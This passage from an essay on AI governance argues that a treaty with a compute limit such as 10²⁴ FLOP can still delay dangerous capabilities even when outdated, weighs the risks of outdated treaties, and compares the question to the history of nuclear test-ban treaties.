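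The argument's last step, that an outdated definition makes a treaty pointless, is its weakest. By the erosion formula, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could delay a dangerous capability by two to four years even if nobody ever revised it. How much that delay helps depends on how people use it. In Gan's example, a two-year mutual pause with continued safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the danger ends once the first country reaches the final level of capability. If each country remains a danger until it reaches that level itself, the chance after the same pause is 79%. The inputs are assumptions, but the gap between the results shows why a temporary treaty needs a plan for what follows.

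An outdated treaty can also do harm. Governments may feel safer than they are, and parties that obey an old limit may fall behind a country that never joined. Finke thinks one likely reason for a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances and leave is that a non-party has a realistic chance of overtaking the members. These risks are a reason to include margins, reviews and a way out, though, and they have to be weighed against the harm of having no rule. If governments waited for a definition that never aged, several of the changes on Barnett's list could happen in the meantime and would be almost impossible to undo.

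The history of nuclear testing also suggests that a treaty's usefulness depends on more than its definition. The United States and the Soviet Union announced in 1976 that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit, although the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, according to FAS. They eventually shared data from their testing programmes for the first time, and joint experiments in measuring explosions led to ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has a definition that will rarely need updating because it bans "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests. It is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026).
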